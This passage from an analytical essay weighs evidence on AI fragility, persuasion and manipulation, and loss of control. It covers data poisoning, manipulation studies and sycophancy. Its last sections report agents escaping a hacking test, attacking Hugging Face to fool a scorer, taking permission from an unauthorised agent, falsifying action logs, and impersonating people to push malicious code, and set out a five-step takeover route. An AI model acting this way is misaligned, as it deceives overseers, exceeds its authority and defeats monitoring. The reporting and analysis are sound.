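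In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needed around 250 poisoned documents, and that this number stayed nearly the same across the models they tested. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest dataset was more than forty times the size of the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which was reassuring because even a thousandth of a modern dataset is an enormous amount of text.

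One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but the pages would still have to get past the developer's filters and into the training data. The strongest models are also much larger than any in the study. In the main experiments, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and it may be harder to plant one that makes a model lie convincingly or leak secrets. The finding does not show that criminals can easily corrupt the leading chatbots, but it removes one reason for thinking they can't, which is that bigger models would dilute the poison.

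### Planted propaganda

Propagandists may already be trying to fool chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked chatbots about false stories that the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, was known to have spread. In March 2025 it reported that the chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The figure does not measure how often everyday answers contain Russian propaganda, but it suggests that someone who asks about one of these stories may well be told it is true.

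Other researchers, who ran a small audit of their own, suspect that foreign manipulation matters less than the uneven quality of information online. Suppose a rumour spreads that a minister has secretly bought a villa abroad. Serious newspapers ignore it because there is nothing to report, so the only pages about the villa are on propaganda sites. A chatbot that searches the web for an answer finds those pages and repeats their claims, even if nobody wrote them with chatbots in mind.

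These explanations call for different remedies. If the sites are manipulating chatbots, developers should identify and block them. If the problem is a lack of good information, blocking one network will leave the same gap for the next, so it would help more for trustworthy outlets to cover neglected subjects. The audit was preliminary, and both causes could be at work. Either way, people rarely notice the weakness, because an answer based on a single bad source can look as confident as a well-supported one.

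### What the same kind of system can do

"Dumb" can also mean unable to do much, and the evidence on that changed very quickly in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that uses simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. It was designed to expose the gap between people and machines, and people can solve every game. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the highest score among leading models was 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

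By the summer the best models were helping to settle open questions in mathematics but still could not play these games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's score of 7.8% "scandalous", given how good it was at almost everything else. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3%. Both results come from the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on that setup with 81.2%. In an adapted setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

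Changing the software around the model changed its score by thirty points. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models, since it tests them all on equal terms. The adapted setup is closer to how customers use the models, and it lets them keep their reasoning from one move to the next, as human players do.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. It finds that, in the adapted setup, the model needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after machines learned to finish the games. The foundation does not call the result human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life.

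Progress in mathematics was just as fast. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, after giving its model about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. At least three of the results were good enough to win a Fields Medal, the highest honour for young mathematicians. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, which is not unusual in research mathematics.

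In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, pokes fun at "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that critics use to imply that language models only recombine words they have seen. The models could not have copied this proof, because there was no earlier one.

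Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026), says that the Riemann Hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He adds that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. His first point answers a sceptic's possible objection that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it, and that people notice only those.

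A better objection is that the model's success may depend on the kind of task. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, calls GPT-6 Astra impressive but expects it to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He thinks the key question is how robust its new abilities are, and nobody knows the answer. Early reports give him some support. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that users complained of failures in the same week that the model's perfect score made news.

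But some of the tasks that a computer can verify are dangerous. A program can check whether an attempt to break into a server succeeded, and whether a change to an AI model made it better. Yudkowsky worries that the methods behind the Riemann proof would work for anything people can test, including AI development. If Marcus and Yudkowsky are both right, AI could remain unreliable in a doctor's surgery while becoming extremely good at hacking.

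### Fragile and able at once

The contests measure AI models by their worst attempts and the proofs measure them by their best, so a model with the same error rate can look hopeless in one and brilliant in the other. OpenAI's model failed to produce even a partial result on about nine in ten of its 4,000 problems, but people rightly celebrated the rest, because a failed attempt in mathematics does little harm and a proof is permanent. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attacks, which may still not be enough, because one successful attack can empty an account.

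The evidence therefore mostly supports the premise that AI is fragile. Prompt injection still works against the best models researchers have publicly tested, defences tend to stop old attacks better than new ones, and Waymo's cars still fail in unusual situations. But fragile systems can be safer on average than people, and good training can make a model many times harder to fool.

Being easily fooled does not make an AI system incapable. KataGo was superhuman and still lost to poor players, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered difficult science questions well but was the easiest model in its contest to hijack. This undermines LeCun's assurance that present AI is not smart enough to be a threat, insofar as he bases it on the mistakes AI makes. It also changes Bundy's argument. He feared that people would overrate a machine because it was good at one thing, and they are more likely to do so with a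 machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis than they were with a chess computer.

An easily fooled AI system is also more dangerous when it is more capable. Someone who fools a weak email assistant can misfile a few messages, but someone who hijacks an agent that can write software and find security flaws can use those skills.

The Go experiments give little reason to rely on AI's fragility as protection against loss of control, even though people could perhaps trick a runaway AI as they tricked KataGo. Wang and colleagues trained their attackers over many games against a program that did not change in response, and losing had no consequences. People trying to stop an escaped agent might not get any practice games, and criminals could use the same tricks to take it over first.

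## How much AI systems manipulate people

The case for worrying about weak AI depends partly on the claim that AI systems manipulate people. This needs separate evidence from attacks in which people manipulate AI, such as using hidden text to hijack an email assistant. Researchers have looked for manipulation by AI in political chatbots, social media feeds, fraud, and chatbots that flatter or befriend their users.

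Studies of AI manipulation are easy to misread, because they can measure an ability without measuring any harm. An experiment in which a chatbot changes volunteers' minds shows what AI can do, but the volunteers lose nothing. When a pensioner sends her savings to a caller who has cloned her grandson's voice, she is harmed, but the caller might have fooled her without AI. It also matters how a chatbot changed someone's mind, since fair persuasion is not manipulation.

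### Chatbots that argue about politics

Two large sets of experiments appeared in December 2025, one in the journal *Science* and one in *Nature*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the *Science* study, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, had between two and ten exchanges with a model that argued for one side, and then gave a new rating. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The size of the effect is

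average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

In the average condition, this came to 9.4 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a ten-point shift would have faded to about four points.

Psychological tactics contributed little to the models' persuasiveness. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The most effective of the eight strategies tested was to offer plenty of facts and evidence.

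The way developers trained a model mattered more than its size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most promising of at least a dozen draft replies. This suggests that safeguards on the leading chatbots would not be enough, though it doesn't quite show that a campaign could manage without a large company's technology, because the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o.

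Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they disagreed at the start. In those conditions the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, six or seven of them wrong.

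The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, however. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real information. People apparently responded to the quantity of information, and models make more mistakes when they have to produce a lot of it. Voters still end up misinformed, but the cause looks more like error than skilled deception.

In their *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans rated Kamala Harris against Donald Trump and then talked to a chatbot that openly supported one of them (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).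 David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

The effects were larger elsewhere. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland, where about one in ten respondents changed how they said they would vote. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a double-digit shift. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, whereas few had thought much about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, chatbots may have more influence over obscure referendums and local contests than over presidential elections.

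*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the *Nature* study, reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month. The study's researchers told the chatbots to stick to the truth, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

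### AI against expert persuaders

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that prediction by comparing AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 typed conversations.

The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

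The AI's advantage was speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI therefore didn't judge people better than the debaters did, and its lead depends on people being willing to read long messages.

In a final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children. The experiment measured behavior rather than survey opinions, and it refutes the idea that trained humans can match AI at persuasion, at least in writing. It does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, which concerns persuading people to act against their own interests, because giving to a children's charity hardly counts as that.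 No ethics committee would approve a test of whether a chatbot could persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

### Deliberate manipulation

Most of these experiments measured persuasion, whether fair or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) looked for manipulation directly. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided pretend money between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements.

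About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was told not to deceive anyone. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was told to use manipulative tactics, including false urgency, appeals to fear and making people doubt their own perceptions.

In the policy conversations, the model instructed to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies. The other model, which had no such instructions, did so in 8.8%. But the more manipulative model was often no more effective. On public policy, the two did about equally well, and both beat the cards. Instructions to manipulate did help in some cases, for example in strengthening people's existing preference for a fund and in changing their minds about supplements.

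Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt more often when it is already failing to persuade someone.

The financial conversations had the largest effects and the health ones the smallest, and Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones. Results from testing a chatbot on British voters may therefore not hold for Indian investors. Participants could lose at most a small bonus, and the funds and supplements were fictional. The study shows that a leading model can manipulate people when told to, but it did not measure how much harm such manipulation has caused.

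### The difference between a participant and a voter

Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), the fullest statement of the sceptical case, points out that people might not engage with a chatbot in the same way if they weren't paid.

People in a study have set aside time to talk to the chatbot and are paid to give it their attention, and nobody from the other side interrupts. Outside a study, someone who gets a message from a campaign's chatbot while cooking can delete it after a few words. Even people who reply will still see the opposing party's advertisements and hear what their relatives think before they vote.

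The experiments measure the effect on people who talk with a chatbot, but the effect on an election also depends on how many people do so. Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of voters to have a full conversation with its chatbot, and one in ten of them changes sides, as in the experiments in Canada and Poland. Then one voter in 500 has switched. If two thirds of those switch back within a month, the lasting change is one voter in 1,500, which would matter only in a very close race.

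Some evidence suggests that people don't find such conversations tedious. Participants in the *Science* study could collect their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average. This shows that people will continue a political conversation with AI, but not that they will start one. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck.

The bottleneck would matter less if the persuasion came from an assistant that people already used. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a third of voters relied on one assistant and its owner quietly tilted its answers, the same arithmetic would give one voter in 30. The real number could be much smaller, because a slight tilt is weaker than an open argument. It could also be larger, because participants in the *Nature* study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them,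 while users of a tilted assistant would not know. We can learn little about this case from the experiments. It is more worrying than a campaign's chatbot, and it would give the power to AI companies and whoever can pressure them.

### What social media feeds do

The algorithms that rank posts on social media already reach an audience, and they are the clearest example of narrow AI steering people. They resemble what Lawrence called System Zero because they can influence users without understanding anything about them.

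For years the best experiments found little political effect. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with a list of the latest posts. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or in polarisation.

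Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest that researchers running such experiments had looked for the effect in the wrong place. In the summer of 2023, working without the company's involvement, they paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

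| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and those in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. The ranked feed showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations. Some users began to follow conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and kept following them after it was switched off. Switching off an algorithm may therefore do little to undo its influence.

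This may explain the Facebook and Instagram results, but it doesn't prove that those platforms had changed anyone's politics. The effect on X came from people who had previously chosen the chronological feed, who may not be typical. Switching the algorithm on did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one, and the study did not measure votes.

It is also not clear that anyone was manipulating users on purpose. Elon Musk owned X by 2023, but an earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before he bought the company. Lawrence thought the spread of fake news was unintended, and this effect could be too.

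In another experiment, during the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used a software tool to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 people, moving posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democracy up or down. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* reports that after ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by just over two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Because the researchers used their own ranking, the result shows that a platform could change its users' feelings this way, but doesn't show whether X has done so.

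### Fraud

Fraud is the only form of AI manipulation with an official count of losses. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, and often used chatbots that can hold thousands of different conversations at once or fake videos of celebrities. People over 60 lost about $352 million.

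The most publicized AI frauds use voice cloning. A criminal might phone a grandmother in her grandson's voice and claim to have been in a car crash. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams of this kind, less than a hundredth of the losses to AI-related investment fraud.

AI-related complaints also accounted for a small share of the losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025. The centre received just over a million complaints that year, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About 2% of them involved AI, and these accounted for about 4% of the money lost.

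The true figure could be higher or lower. According to the FBI, many victims never learn that the stranger who recommended a cryptocurrency was a chatbot. But some of the scams in complaints that mention AI might have succeeded without it, since investment scams worked very well before chatbots existed. The average loss was about $145,000 in investment complaints that mentioned AI, compared with about $118,000 in all investment complaints. AI may help criminals take more from each victim, or people who lose more may describe the fraud in greater detail.

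beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a much larger estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, which puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The federation started from the FBI's data and allowed for crimes that nobody reports. Its estimate for all online crime is about seven times the FBI's total, and so is its estimate for AI. The larger number is therefore not independent evidence of how much fraud AI causes.

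The FBI did not record AI separately for earlier years, so nobody can tell from these reports how fast the losses are growing. The reports do support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI helps fraudsters mostly by cutting their costs. A criminal who once needed many people to keep up hundreds of false friendships can now have software write the messages.

### Fakes in elections

AI-generated content was rare in American campaign advertising in 2024 and common by 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (2026) cites a count in which spending on these ads for the November midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including one of a speech that a Senate candidate in Texas never gave.

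By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (2026). The lack of disclosure deceives viewers about something important when the AI content is a fake speech, but not when it is an image of a sunset.

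The $187 million measures what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, not how many votes changed. Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of the advertisements, and the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. The party might have done even worse without the advertisements, so the losses do not prove that they failed. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show the advertisements to some voters and not to others, and then compare how the two groups voted.

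### Why the fears may be overblown

Simon and Altay argue that people have greatly overestimated the effect of AI on elections, partly because it is hard to persuade large numbers of people of anything. Most voters have long-standing party loyalties. A review of 40 field experiments in American general elections estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices. In another study, nearly two million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If $15 billion of campaign spending in one election cycle persuades so few people, cheaper advertisements are unlikely to transform politics.

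AI can produce unlimited false stories, but they have no effect until somebody sees them. People have limited attention and give most of it to a few sources they already trust. False stories mostly reach a small group who go looking for them, and those people already have more than they can read. Doubling the number of articles that say vaccines are poisonous will not make someone who already believes it twice as convinced. Simon and Altay conclude that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply.

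They also doubt that more realistic fakes will be more successful. A propagandist can already take a real photograph from one war and say it shows another. People who share it care more about whether it supports their side than how convincing it looks. The source also matters more than the picture quality. A blurred clip from the BBC persuades more people than a perfect one from a stranger, and AI cannot easily give a fake the BBC's credibility.

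They also argue that people are not especially gullible. Research covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries found that people are good at recognising false news and, when they make mistakes, tend to doubt true news. People usually think others are easier to fool than they are themselves, which may help explain why fear of misinformation is so widespread.

The elections of 2024 fit this account. In the best-known American incident, automated calls in New Hampshire used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting. The calls reached up to 20,000 voters, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*, which also reports that the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered any results. Simon and Altay think that alarm about AI draws attention away from larger threats to democracy, such as politicians who lie, officials who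 keep citizens from voting and attacks on journalists.

Simon and Altay's case is strongest for fake images and articles, which compete with everything else online, and weaker for chatbots. A chatbot can answer a voter's particular objection, and in the *Science* study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The evidence that advertising hardly works therefore does not directly apply to chatbots. Simon and Altay accept that chatbots can change minds, but note that they seem to do so mainly by giving people good information. In one experiment, a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories without reducing belief in a real one, the CIA's MK Ultra programme. This is less reassuring because the most persuasive models in the *Science* study were also among the least accurate.

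The record from 2024 is also a poor guide to later elections. If campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting AI advertisements in 2026, they spent barely $60,000 in 2024, a tiny sum in American politics. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of people used generative AI for political news. Chatbots could not have swayed an election in which so few voters consulted them, but that doesn't mean they will have as little influence when many more do.

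### Flattery and companionship

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. Developers train models partly on users' approval, so a model can learn sycophancy, a tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering.

Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. People who received flattering replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing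 to use it again, so a company that made its model less flattering might lose customers. The experiments measured only what people intended to do right after the conversation, not whether they later made up.

The effects of longer use are harder to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more.

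The gravest concern is about users who are already in danger. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people. This is an estimate of how many vulnerable people confide in ChatGPT, not how many it harms, and a good reply could save a life. But some families believe that chatbots' bad replies have led to deaths. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility.

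Such cases are strong reasons to improve the chatbots, but they cannot show how common the harm is. Sharma and colleagues found that severe cases were rare in conversations with Claude, but so many people now use chatbots that even a very low rate could affect a great many of them. The large experiments on persuasion do not show how common the harm is either, because their participants were ordinary adults having short conversations about public questions. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing.

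### Measured harm and measured ability

Fraud comes closest to being a measured harm, because victims have reported specific sums. But nobody has measured how much of that money they would have kept if the criminals had not had AI. Even if AI caused all $893 million of the reported losses, it would account for a small share of the losses from online crime.

The X experiment measured an influence on people using a real product, which none of the chatbot studies did. It is harder to say whether that influence was harmful. A reader loses nothing by becoming more conservative after seeing good arguments, but he has some reason to complain if his feed hid the other side without his knowledge, whichever way his views moved.

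Flattery by chatbots has probably hurt some people badly, but there is no reliable count. Researchers have measured political chatbots' ability to persuade, but not their effect in actual use. That ability is considerable, since AI can out-argue champion debaters while making claims that are often false. An AI that needed human help to escape control could use the same ability. The evidence does not yet support the claim that AI manipulation is already doing large harm in elections, but it does not rule out such harm in future elections, especially if voters come to rely on assistants whose owners have a stake in the result.

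## What the record says about loss of control

An AI agent has already tried to trick people into helping it do something nobody had authorised. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well agents could hack. One agent invented several people and posed as them to press a volunteer on a public software project to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts this among three major incidents in which agents got out of a test environment and acted without permission.

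### The July incident

The best known of the three took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline left their test environment, shared their discoveries and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 agents attacked the company and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR took no payment, but the inquiry covered only one week and relied on records that OpenAI supplied.

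The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort was pointless, because the company's version of the scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

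The agents were also gullible. In July, one of them held back because attacking a real company was outside its task. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if someone in charge had given permission. An email assistant that obeys an advertisement makes much the same mistake. Neither "dumb" nor "superhuman" describes these agents well, because they could break into a company but also accepted permission from an agent that had no authority to give it.

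The incident was a loss of control that did little damage. The agents obtained some private data, and OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening. People disagree about what the incident implies for later systems.

### Badly built enclosures

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents. LeCun says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" inside enclosures that were "leaky and horribly designed". He calls the incidents totally preventable and thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

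Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, gives a similar account in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practice and argues that talk of machines with intentions lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Security professor Oli Buckley, whom Haggstrom quotes in *Going rogue*, says people built a test that rewarded reaching a goal and deliberately relaxed some of the usual controls.

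OpenAI's findings support the claim that the attack was preventable. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

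LeCun's claim that the agents did as they were asked is harder to accept. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", and some agents refused to take part because they judged it unethical. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave, so outsiders cannot be certain whether the agents followed them.

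LeCun might mean that the agents sought a high score because their training had rewarded it. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. But people who fear loss of control are worried about exactly this kind of system, one that pursues what its makers rewarded instead of what they wanted. If LeCun does mean this, he is describing the same problem and disagrees with them only about how easily a better enclosure would contain it.

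### A security story

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, seek a middle position. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and call the incidents "primarily a security story". They also agree with AI safety researchers that preventing such incidents is urgent and that thirty-year-old security methods alone will not solve the problem.

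They argue that an agent acting against orders should be judged by the specific harms it could do, and they reject the assumption that it is inherently catastrophic. Cyberattacks are an urgent danger because agents can carry them out from start to finish by themselves. Biological weapons and military AI need defences of their own. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

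Their main reason for optimism is what they call the continuity hypothesis. They expect dangerous behaviour to appear in weak forms before strong ones, which would give people time to respond. The July agents fit this expectation, since they attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

Kapoor and Narayanan also list mistakes in their 2025 essay. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before its release. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also gave too little weight to how unevenly AI's abilities develop ("jaggedness"), so they underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity.

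These corrections weaken their earlier case more than the middle position suggests. That case relied heavily on slow adoption, since a machine that nobody has put in charge of anything can do little damage. The July agents did their damage without anyone adopting them, during a test in a company that had every reason to know the risks. Slow adoption still limits how much an AI can control in hospitals or factories, but it offers little protection against one that can break into computers.

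### A warning shot

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. She found hundreds of agents working together on long projects, including some that would fail their own tasks to help the group. She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately.

Cotra was also struck by the agents' attempts to falsify records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that misreported these actions. The attempts she saw were small and fairly obvious, but the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not a human investigator. This is an important objection to Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism, because the agents' failure to hide from people is less reassuring if they were hardly trying to.

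She judges that, compared with the simple cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident went more than half the way towards a full takeover. The route she has in mind would begin inside an AI company:

1. A group of agents establishes a hidden presence on the company's computers.
2. It interferes with the systems that should detect it.
3. The company, unaware, goes on training more capable models, and the group draws them in.
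4. The company leaves more and more of its work to these models, until the group effectively runs it.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems.

Cotra thinks leading agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, but she does not predict a takeover by then. "More than half the way" is an impression, not a measurement, and every later step requires the agents to stay hidden from a company that now has strong reasons to look for them. The July agents also had trouble working together. OpenAI describes some interfering with others' work and ignoring requests to pause.

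Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, emphasize the year as a whole more than any one incident. In 2025 agents were automating software tasks that took hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model that the three writers consider as good at hacking as a nation state, and in May OpenAI's agents began escaping containment. That trend matters regardless of who was to blame for the containment failures, though it shows growing ability more clearly than growing hostility.

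### What should happen next if each is right

If LeCun is right, breakouts should become rare once companies build proper enclosures, even as their models improve. Kapoor and Narayanan's view implies a series of gradually worsening incidents, mostly in computer security, each prompting a response. Gary Marcus also expects more incidents of this type (Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*). On Cotra's view, there could be a more worrying period in which visible incidents stop because the agents have learned to conceal them.

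A year with no apparent incidents would therefore be hard to interpret. LeCun could take it as proof that the enclosures worked, and Cotra could not rule out that the agents had become better at hiding. To find out which explanation was right, outside investigators would need regular access to companies' internal records, including from periods when nothing appears to have gone wrong, whereas METR and Redwood saw one week that OpenAI had chosen.

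The evidence from other companies so far fits part of each view. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within about a month of OpenAI's, according to the Washington Examiner. Similar failures at several companies support LeCun's low opinion of their security, but they also make it less likely that every company will fix the problem just because a fix exists.

### Whether the checkpoint worked

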